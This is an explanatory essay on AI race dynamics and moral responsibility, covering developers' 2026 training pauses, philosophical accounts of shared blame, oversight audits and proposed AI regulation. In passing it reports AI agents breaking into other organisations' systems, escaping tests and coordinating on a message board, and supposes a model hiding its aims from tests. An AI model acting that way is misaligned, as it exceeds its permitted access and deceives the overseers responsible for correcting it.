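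A good player in a stag hunt would match careful rivals. But Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it warned that it would often lack the information to tell. Williams and Freund also concluded from Anthropic's reasoning that, if collective action was the real problem, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation that would bind everyone. Amodei did propose such legislation, but only nine months later.

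### Slowing down alone

If the race were a complete trap, no company could slow down by itself, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the late summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the July statement for the pauses. A simpler explanation is that both companies had just discovered their agents breaking into other organisations' systems. The pauses came close together, so neither company can have fallen far behind the other.

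Anthropic went further in September, when it committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with the kind of access employees have, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had begun working with them. It had also postponed releases and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Its leaders were under pressure from inside the company as well. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their strongest internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

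Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Six weeks is between about half and 70% of that. The two delays aren't quite alike, but comparing them gives a rough idea of how long a leading company will wait on its own, and how much longer its chief executive would wait if every company had to.

Amodei writes that the dangers of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", as well as on how societies govern it. He also thinks competition can raise standards, which he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of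 its mission. This is his own account, and he has an obvious interest in people believing it.

He gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. Only the first is about a race. He says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, and a fully trapped company could hardly make that promise.

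A company in a race may be able to delay by six weeks but not by two years. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. It is harder to say whether Anthropic has been as cautious as its position allows.

### Who gains from restraint?

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of manifestos by technology executives, thinks it has not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier*, points out that the company asking for restraint was winning. Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row, was preparing to sell shares and boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

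Karpf also objects that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, partly because they would make its rivals adopt practices it already has. He doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because they would work beside Anthropic employees who had the same skills and might earn five times as much. He expects the evaluators would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

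The best reply is that Anthropic's rivals Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the plan. Companies trying to catch up should have opposed it if it served only to protect Anthropic's lead. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own share sale, which is the sacrifice Karpf had looked for in Amodei. But Karpf's point about winning still has some merit, because Anthropic's policy promises a delay when it is clearly ahead. The company could answer that, before delaying, it would also need clear evidence that nobody else was about to build a comparable model.

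Support from rivals does not rule out that the big companies are acting together against small ones. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but the many makers of small, specialised models cannot. He is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies, since a bill of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and half of revenue for one that takes in $20 million.

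Lawmakers could meet this objection by exempting small developers. Anthropic had already recommended in its February policy that regulators try to spare them unnecessary work, and had suggested that a developer might cover a whole category of models with one analysis. VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply from safety advocates, who warn that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them. The two replies conflict, because an exemption would leave out some of the models that worry the advocates. Neither reply is evidence about Amodei's motives, but a rule that helps the company proposing it can also be the rule that a company trapped in a race needs.

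### Do the builders think the danger is smaller?

Many executives may be less worried than their critics. They would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so they have a strong reason not to cause one. If they go fast anyway, they may think the risk is low or that the benefits, such as longer lives and great wealth, justify it. One defender of this view argued in an online debate that companies that wanted everyone to slow down would be lobbying for it, and said they knew of none that were. By November 2026 several company leaders were publicly asking for binding limits. If their lobbyists are asking for the same thing, this suggests that their companies do want everyone to slow down.

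Some of the people building AI also give high estimates of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. People who give such estimates and keep building AI are not playing down the risk, at least in what they say.

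Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it, try to explain this behaviour in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. They accept that the trap is part of the explanation. Musk, for instance, said in 2025 that AI was coming whether he took part or not, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. But Yudkowsky and Soares think people who like game theory make too much of such reasoning.

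Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on habit. Engineers generally design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's lower figure of 10 percent is 10,000 times as high, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people in AI have grown used to risks that would horrify other engineers. They compare people in AI with anaesthetists, whose patients died at a rate of between 1 and 10 in 10,000 for more than two decades. The rate fell about a hundredfold after the profession adopted some simple monitoring standards in the 1980s. Until then, anaesthetists had thought their record was good compared with that of surgeons, and they had not been racing anyone.

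Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some leaders don't fully believe their own warnings, and that people who did believe such warnings never founded AI companies, which would be another case of selection. They point out that AI researchers now often justify their work by saying China would otherwise get there first, but that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that much of this is guesswork about what other people think. Their examples of inventors who harmed themselves, such as Max Valier, a rocket pioneer killed when an experimental engine exploded in 1930, show that such recklessness happens but not how common it is. The change of justification is better evidence, though a reason someone adopts late can still be a good one.

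Disagreement about the danger can also trap developers. Suppose one developer thinks the danger is negligible and moves fast. A more worried developer may then decide that the world faces a serious risk anyway, and that the little its own models would add hardly matters. If five developers reason this way and each adds an independent 3% chance of catastrophe, the total is about 14%, a risk that perhaps none of the worried ones would have accepted.

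### Is it a race at all?

In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (TIME, 2023), Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, rejects the comparison with an arms race. She argues that in a classic arms race one side could get ahead and win, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself, in which case even whoever finishes first loses by rushing.

Grace prefers to picture a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one of them reasons that Bob might sprint, and that she could sprint more carefully than Bob.

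Whether she should sprint depends on how much danger she adds. Suppose that Bob is already sprinting, the ice has a 40% chance of breaking, a share of the riches is worth 1, and drowning is worth −10. If she walks, Bob takes all the riches when the ice holds, so her expected value is −4. If she sprints, she gets a share when the ice holds, so her expected value is (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, where *p* is the probability that the ice breaks with both of them sprinting. This is better than −4 only if *p* is below about 45%, so she should sprint only if she adds less than about five percentage points to the danger. A developer who is sure that its own AI is safer than a rival's will tend to think that it adds little danger by racing, and this confidence can keep a race going even when nobody is greedy.

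Grace also asks whose payoffs count. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal. Calling the situation an arms race gives them a respectable reason to pursue their own interests. Even in a real trap, people can still talk to one another, make commitments, check that others keep them and ask governments for rules.

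Grace's argument is less persuasive to anyone who thinks that coming second would be as bad as falling through the ice. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". Companies also compete for customers and investors long before any AI could take over, so they might run an ordinary race for years. The argument is strongest for the last stretch, when systems are powerful enough to escape control.

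### What would tell the explanations apart?

Some of the most discussed events fit all three explanations. A company might keep training stronger models because it fears its rivals, wants the money or thinks the risk is acceptable. Anthropic might have dropped its pause pledge for any of these reasons, and people at the company gave more than one of them.

The delays of 2026 are more informative. They rule out a complete trap and count against the simplest version of the choice explanation, since a company that cared only about winning would not hold back its next model for six weeks. Leaders in a looser trap could still have delayed, and so could leaders who had become more worried. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers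 to learn much about alignment from them. The disagreement explanation predicts this sort of change as the evidence changes.

A binding limit would be a better test than any of these. A company that supports a rule under which it would lose its lead probably means what it says about being trapped, while support for a rule it already meets is much weaker evidence. No such law existed by early December 2026, but if Congress takes up Amodei's proposals, the companies' lobbyists will have to argue for or against particular clauses. A company's behavior would also be revealing if it gained a long lead and kept going at the same speed, because it could no longer blame its rivals.

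The evidence so far best fits the view that Anthropic and OpenAI are partly trapped. Both can cope with delays of weeks, and have done so, but neither has shown that it could safely delay for a year. The explanation may be different for other companies, and even for two people at the same company.

The answer can also change over time, because earlier choices helped create the pressure to race. Musk backed OpenAI partly because he distrusted Google's leaders with AGI, and Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed. No competitor forced them to enter the field, but each new company gave the others another rival to keep up with.

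## Are people to blame for harm that the structure made likely?

The coach manager with four cheaper rivals could not have kept her weekly brake checks for long, but she could have asked the government for a law on brakes. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position if they can delay a model for weeks but not for a year. Pressure from rivals may excuse part of what people in this position do, and how much it excuses depends on what they knew and what else they could have done.

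### When many people contribute

When a government decision turns out badly, dozens of officials may each have contributed to it, and none of them seems responsible enough to blame. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both responses distort responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each person caused and chose.

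In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome if her act or omission helped cause it and she was not acting in ignorance or under compulsion. People who want to escape blame therefore tend to say that somebody else would have done it, that they didn't know, or that they had no choice.

If "somebody else would have done it" excused one person, it would excuse everyone else too, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if, with nobody else about to do the same, the harm would not have happened without it. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, give the example of Jim, who injures Sally and can't excuse himself by pointing out that John would have hurt her otherwise.

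Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil executive is to blame when a drilling team skips a procedure if he should have known that such lapses were likely while his company was rewarding speed, even if he did not foresee that particular one. Krueger similarly writes that neither good intentions nor a failure to predict exactly how a system would go wrong excuses AI developers.

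"I had no choice" is rarely literally true. Thompson compares officials who say this to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, even though he didn't set the options. Similarly, American regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deeper and riskier water, but they could have made the companies spend more on safety.

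Thompson admits that even after investigators have blamed everyone who deserves it, the harm may be far greater than all the individual faults put together. He suggests asking who had the knowledge and authority to repair a badly designed organisation and didn't. The OpenAI leaders who restarted the hacking tests in July 2026 did not know about the agents' message board, so it would be harsh to blame them for the restart alone. It is fairer to ask who was in charge of the process for getting such warnings to them.

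### A duty to change the structure

The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought blame was the wrong place to start for some harms. Her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) is the sweatshop. Garment workers, some as young as 13, work 10 to 16 hours a day in peak season, often for less than the legal minimum wage. The factory owner says his rivals will undercut him if he pays more. The exporter who places the orders is under pressure from famous brands, and shoppers on another continent can say they have never met any of these people.

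Young still blamed those who do wrong directly, such as the thugs who beat workers and the managers who hire them. But punishing them does little about the conditions that produce sweatshops, and she expected two new factories to open for each one that closed. She therefore described another kind of responsibility, shared by everyone who takes part in an unjust structure, including the shoppers and even the workers. It is a duty to join with others in changing the structure, and having it doesn't make a person guilty. Young also had a practical reason for leaving guilt out, since people who feel accused tend to make excuses or accuse someone else.

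The duty is larger for some people than for others. *Responsibility for Justice*, a review of Young's last book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that she thought it depends on a person's power over the problem, privilege (which makes it easier to change habits), interest in seeing the problem solved, and ability to act together with others. In the race to build AI, a chief executive has the most power. Well-paid researchers are privileged enough to afford to change jobs. Workers whom AI may replace have a strong interest in slowing the race, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* showed that staff can act together.

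Beck (2020) points out in *Two forms of responsibility* that these considerations can conflict. Those with the most power to change a structure often have the least interest in doing so, as with countries that export fossil fuels.

#### Does this let people off?

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to the same book, objected to separating the duty from guilt. She wrote that someone who has a duty to act and lets the time for it pass "is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility", since otherwise that person would escape blame for failing to act.

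Barry and Ferracioli add that you have little reason to act on a duty now if nobody will blame you later for neglecting it. Suppose a coach manager could spend this year campaigning for a law on brakes but does nothing. Under Young's approach, she should campaign next year but does not have to answer for this year, and the same thing can happen every year. This also seems unfair to the managers who did campaign, since they have as much to do next year as she does.

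In *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, Guljar (2026) defends Young on the grounds that guilt and shame often make people withdraw. Guljar argues that the campaign against sweatshops succeeded by organising public pressure on powerful companies, without making every shopper feel guilty. Barry and Ferracioli, by contrast, think the campaign worked partly because blaming companies such as Nike was easy for ordinary people to understand.

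Young accepted that people can be criticised for doing nothing, or for doing something useless. Beck sees no reason why that criticism should never amount to blame, and the duty Young describes is more convincing if it sometimes does. The manager need not feel guilty that four rivals undercut her, but she is to blame if she spends ten years in the trade without once supporting a law on brakes, or if she pays a lobbyist to oppose one.

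### "Somebody else would do it anyway"

The *replaceability argument* claims that taking part in something harmful is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway, and perhaps do more harm. Bernard Williams gave the best-known case in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist with poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

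The argument compares the harm George would do in the post with the harm his replacement would do. Suppose the zealous man would do 10 units of harm a year and George would do 6. George seems to prevent 4 units by accepting, but the zealous man still needs a job. If he goes to a second weapons laboratory that would otherwise have left a post empty, he does his 10 units there. The total is then 16 if George takes the job and 10 if he declines.

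Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarises Williams's objection as a complaint that utilitarians, who judge acts only by their results, hold people responsible for too much, including what other people do. They also treat George's deepest convictions as one more item to weigh against the rest, and Williams thought no one could accept that and keep his integrity. An opponent could reply that George's integrity does not help anyone killed by the zealous man's weapons.

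#### Contributions too small to notice

People also excuse themselves by saying that their own part is tiny. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover described a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover argued that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total, which is still a hundred beans.

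Derek Parfit made the example harsher in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly raises the electric current passing through each of a thousand victims. No single press makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse, but together they leave every victim in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it harms nobody by itself.

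An AI researcher's contribution can be similarly hard to see. If a thousand researchers together bring a dangerous system forward by three years, each has brought it forward by about a day. Nobody would notice a difference of one day, but the extra three years might have been enough time to make the system safe.

#### What the comparison leaves out

In a race, even an honest comparison of George with his replacement is too narrow, because a new recruit can also speed up the whole race. If she takes a job that an equally good researcher would have had, and that researcher joins a rival instead, the field has gained a researcher.

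Her decision also influences other people. If a researcher known for her concern about safety joins a company, her friends may decide that working there is respectable. If she refuses and says why, some of them may refuse too.

Joining can also change her own judgement. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes a senior employee at an AI start-up who thought there was a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. Asked why he kept building it, he said that in the meantime he got "to have a nice house and car". Someone who joins intending to leave if the work becomes too dangerous will have to recognise when that happens, while her salary, friendships and reputation all give her reasons not to. Joseph Rotblat is the only Manhattan Project scientist known to have recognised that point and left.

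#### A careful company at the frontier

The same reasoning applies to a safety-minded company deciding whether to enter the race. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if the company stays out. If it enters, it has a 30% chance of building the decisive system first, and a 10% chance of causing disaster if it does. The overall risk then depends on how its entry changes its rivals' behaviour.

| How rivals react | Risk if a rival is first | Overall risk |
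|---|---|---|
| They copy its precautions | 15% | 13.5% |
| They carry on as before | 20% | 17% |
| They hurry | 25% | 20.5% |

Entering the race makes the world safer unless it raises the rivals' risk above about 24%. Supporters of Anthropic can point out that other companies adopted safety policies like its own. Anthropic can also study the most capable models directly, and governments listen to it partly because it builds them. Its critics can answer that it added a strong rival to the race and has since dropped its pledge to pause.

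The founders' confidence is weak evidence for either side, because if the leaders of three companies each believe theirs is the safest, at least two of them are wrong.

#### A careful researcher

*Making Sense of the Death Race* describes how a worried researcher at OpenAI might reason. She thinks OpenAI will probably destroy the world even if she stays away, and Google would do it if OpenAI closed, but by joining she can earn a six- or seven-figure salary while it lasts. This is the least attractive form of the replaceability argument, because she doesn't claim that she would make things safer.

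A better argument for joining an AI company is that some safety research needs access to unreleased models and insiders can press their leaders to slow down. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* got more attention because they worked for the companies concerned. If every worried researcher stayed outside, people without those worries would decide whether a model was ready for release.

However, the argument for joining is weakest for the people who could contribute most. A researcher talented enough to make a company much safer is probably hard to replace, so the company would lose something if she refused. Safety work can also speed up the race, because customers will pay more for a model that does what they ask. The case for joining is therefore strongest for someone whose work would do much more for safety than for capabilities, and who has told people outside the company in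 advance what would make her leave.

If she joins, she is still responsible for what she does there. Even if taking the job was better than leaving it to somebody else, she can't excuse hiding a failed test by saying that her replacement would have hidden it too.

### The man who called himself a cog

Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of Jews to ghettos and death camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, he presented himself as a minor official who had followed orders. Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial, saw in him an inability to think about what he was doing more than any great hatred, and she called this "the banality of evil".

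Arendt did not think this excused him, and she supported the death sentence. Beck describes her argument against the "cog theory", the idea that people are replaceable parts of a system and so bear no personal responsibility for its crimes. She held that a court should consider the system as it would a thief's poverty, which may reduce his guilt but does not remove it. She accepted complete powerlessness as an excuse for not resisting the regime, but she thought people could avoid guilt even under totalitarian rule by withdrawing from public life. An AI researcher who objects to her company's work can withdraw much more easily, since she can usually find another job.

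*Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), by the philosopher and historian Bettina Stangneth, challenged Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. Stangneth studied what Eichmann had written and said in Argentina before his capture, including long recorded conversations in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Among sympathisers, Eichmann boasted that he had done more than follow orders, and regretted that the Nazis had not killed more Jews. Stangneth concluded that he was largely performing when he appeared as a dull bureaucrat at his trial in Jerusalem.

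Arendt had seen only part of this material. Her defenders reply that a fanatic can be thoughtless too, since he may repeat an ideology without examining it. But on Stangneth's evidence, Eichmann was a villain who blamed the structure as a defence. He described himself very differently when his life did not depend on seeming unimportant. So when people claim to have been trapped, it is worth checking what they said to those who would have admired them for choosing freely. For a company, those might be its investors.

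### Who gains from which explanation?

Companies have often preferred to blame harm on individual failings. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein distinguish policies that try to change individuals from policies that change the system they live in. They argue that companies opposed to regulation promote the first kind. The oil company BP helped popularise the "carbon footprint", which invited people to calculate their own emissions. Makers of drinks and packaging paid for campaigns against litterbugs while opposing laws that would have made them take back their bottles. Chater and Loewenstein had spent years working on policies aimed at individuals, and regretted that this work may have distracted from larger reforms.

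Some experimental evidence supports their worry. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a nudge towards green electricity. The effect shrank when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. People may therefore support both kinds of policy if they know roughly how much each can do.

A company benefits from blaming an individual when that person is someone else, such as a careless customer or a junior employee. When critics accuse the company itself, it benefits more from blaming structural pressures. For example, an AI company might blame malicious users for a fraud committed with its model, and blame competition for its own decision to release the model early. Both explanations could be true, but outsiders have reason to check them because each directs attention away from the company's managers.

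Support for a binding limit is as good a test of whether Young's factory owners mean it when they blame competition as it is for AI companies. Young notes that governments usually justify labour standards as protecting decent employers from being undersold, so an owner who blames his rivals but lobbies against inspectors is using the structure as an excuse.

Public inquiries can also have a motive to leave individuals out. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and said it wanted to give a full account and identify lessons. Thompson quotes one of its two chairmen, who later explained that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson sympathises with the decision but thinks it had a serious drawback, because an account that ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for the next people in the same jobs.

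### Blaming the nearest human

After the self-driving Uber crash, prosecutors charged only the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in the operator's position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. As a *moral crumple zone*, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

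One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but the control panel was misleading. A light went out when the system told a valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and cooling water was escaping. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, so the pilots suddenly had to take over in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious errors, but the automation had also given them few chances to keep up the skills they needed.

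Elish's idea still leaves some operators at fault. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber operator, could have watched the road. But a company can design a job so that even a conscientious person will sometimes fail at it, and then blame that person for the failure.

AI agents make such jobs easy to create. Suppose a company has one person review 600 of its agents' actions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 48 seconds for each. Over 250 working days, she reviews 150,000 actions. If one in a thousand is harmful and she catches 95% of those, she will let seven or eight through every year. Each time, the company can truthfully say that a human approved the action. If it dismisses her, an equally careful replacement will miss about as many.

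## Which remedies fit which kind of failure?

A company treats a reviewer's misses as an individual failure if it dismisses her, and as a structural failure if it halves the 600 agent actions she has to review each day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whole civilisations in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he sorted dangerous technologies in a way that also shows which remedies could work.

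### Four kinds of dangerous invention

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. Devastation here means killing at least 15% of the world's people, more than halving world output for over a decade, or something equally bad. "By default" means in a world like ours, where states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, but thinks we can't reasonably be confident that it doesn't.

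He describes four types. The AI examples in the table are not his.

| Type | Why the harm happens | What could prevent it | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | People expect the benefits to outweigh the costs, and are wrong | Foresight | A model passes every known test while hiding its aims |
| Easy mass harm | A few people want destruction and can now cause it | Policing | A lone attacker uses a model to design a germ |
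| Incentive to strike | Powerful actors gain by doing or risking enormous harm | Coordination | A government strikes first because AI can find its enemy's submarines |
| Many small harms | Each of many actors gains by doing a little damage | Coordination | Companies each hand a little more control to AI |

In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, physicists expected a yield of about 6 megatons, and at most 8, but got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. During the Manhattan Project, physicists had also calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it couldn't. If they had made a similar mistake in that calculation, cooperation would not have saved anyone, since people who all trusted the same wrong answer would have agreed to go ahead.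 Foresight as a remedy follows from Bostrom's definition of this type, though he doesn't list it among his general remedies.

Bostrom then supposes that the physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Germany would not. Foreseeing the danger would not have removed it, so he classes the case as an incentive problem. More research would help only if both sides could agree to wait for it.

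When mass harm is easy to cause, policing is needed because the risk rises so much with the number of people who have access. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon that could destroy a city. If 1,000 people can make the weapon, there is a 0.1% chance that at least one of them would use it. If a million people can, the chance is 63%, and if ten million can, it is practically certain. About ten of those ten million would use it, and an agreement among the rest would not stop them.

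The difference between this type and the last two resembles the replacement test. Only someone with very unusual motives would blow up a city knowing he would suffer greatly for it, whereas a wide range of people with ordinary motives would do the damage under the incentives Bostrom describes. Ordinary incompetence doesn't fit any of the four types well. A developer who ignores a failed test doesn't want to destroy anything, and the result isn't surprising.

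Bostrom thinks full protection against easy mass harm would require constant surveillance of everyone. He also suggests less demanding, partial measures. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. An AI company does something similar when it sells access to a model but keeps the model on its own computers. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

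### Remedies for folly and malice

Competence requirements keep unqualified people out of dangerous jobs. A licensing rule could have stopped Uber from appointing a safety manager with no experience of the work. Such rules work less well in fields where experts are still learning what can go wrong. In 2026, even leading AI researchers underestimated how readily their models would break out of tests.

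Liability makes a developer pay for harm to other people, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth. So the company that could gain $1 billion by releasing a model a month early would still do so, however large the damages a court might award. A fine for skipping the safety tests works better, because the company has to pay it before any disaster. If inspectors catch 60% of those who skip the tests, a $2 billion fine costs $1.2 billion on average, more than the company gains. Neither measure will stop a manager who doesn't see the danger, or a plotter who expects to control the courts.

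#### Audits and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

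If each layer independently caught 70% of dangerous flaws, fewer than 1% would get past all four (0.3 to the fourth power). But the layers are unlikely to be independent, since the board committee learns what the other three choose to report. If a fifth of these flaws are of a kind that none of the four would recognise (the aligned holes in James Reason's Swiss cheese model), about 21% would get through.

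The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Two months later VandeHei and Allen could find no real enforcement. A company that already wanted to catch its own mistakes might find the four layers useful. But the accord would not ease the pressure on a company that feared its rivals, because the signatories did not agree to slow down and face no penalty for skipping an audit.

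#### Staff who object

Employees often notice a danger before an auditor does. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In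 their letter, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers did. A company has good reasons to protect some information, such as a flaw that would let a thief copy its models, and a sincere safety researcher could still be careless with it. But the researchers had no independent judge to appeal to. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) lists three recipients of their letter, all of them OpenAI's own bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

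The researchers also feared that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Suppose ten employees notice a danger and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 97%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%. Even when employees speak up, it may not be enough. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

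A law could name an outside body that staff may approach, list what they may share with it, and make a company justify any later dismissal to an independent judge. That would protect honest objectors without giving everyone permission to leak. Under such a law, somebody other than OpenAI would have examined the evidence in October.

#### Who controls the company

A careful company may also come under pressure from investors who want faster growth. The share structure in Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 gives such investors little power. The company has five classes of common stock and is selling only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's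 IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

This would let Anthropic's leaders delay a model even if most shareholders objected. It would also protect them if they became reckless, because investors could not vote them out. The trust is a limited check on the founders. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

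Changing how votes are arranged inside Anthropic cannot remove its competitors. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will wait for the whole industry to join in before taking other steps to pace development. Its business plan depends on AI that helps to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals without such AI. A month later Amodei announced the six-week training delay, so the company was willing to do a little more alone than the filing suggested.

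### Rules that change the payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, a developer's payoff is 1 higher if it goes fast than if it takes care, whatever its rival chooses. Suppose a regulator catches a developer that goes fast with probability *d* and fines it *F*. Once *d* × *F* is greater than 1, taking care is the better choice for both. If inspectors catch half the offenders, the fine has to be more than 2, and if they catch a tenth, more than 10. Better inspection can therefore replace harsher punishment. In a stag hunt, where the only obstacle is mistrust, inspection might be enough without any fine.

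In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law, which are set out in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The last column of this table is not Amodei's.

| Principle | What companies would have to accept | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Folly |
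| Testing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a government power to block releases or training | Folly and malice |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee | Concealment, and mistrust between rivals |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model may help to build the next ones | The race |
| Pacing | Limits on how fast capabilities grow across the industry | The race |

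Amodei argues that self-regulation cannot be a complete solution, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. A voluntary rule may also be much weaker than a binding one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Amodei's company, will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. He wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

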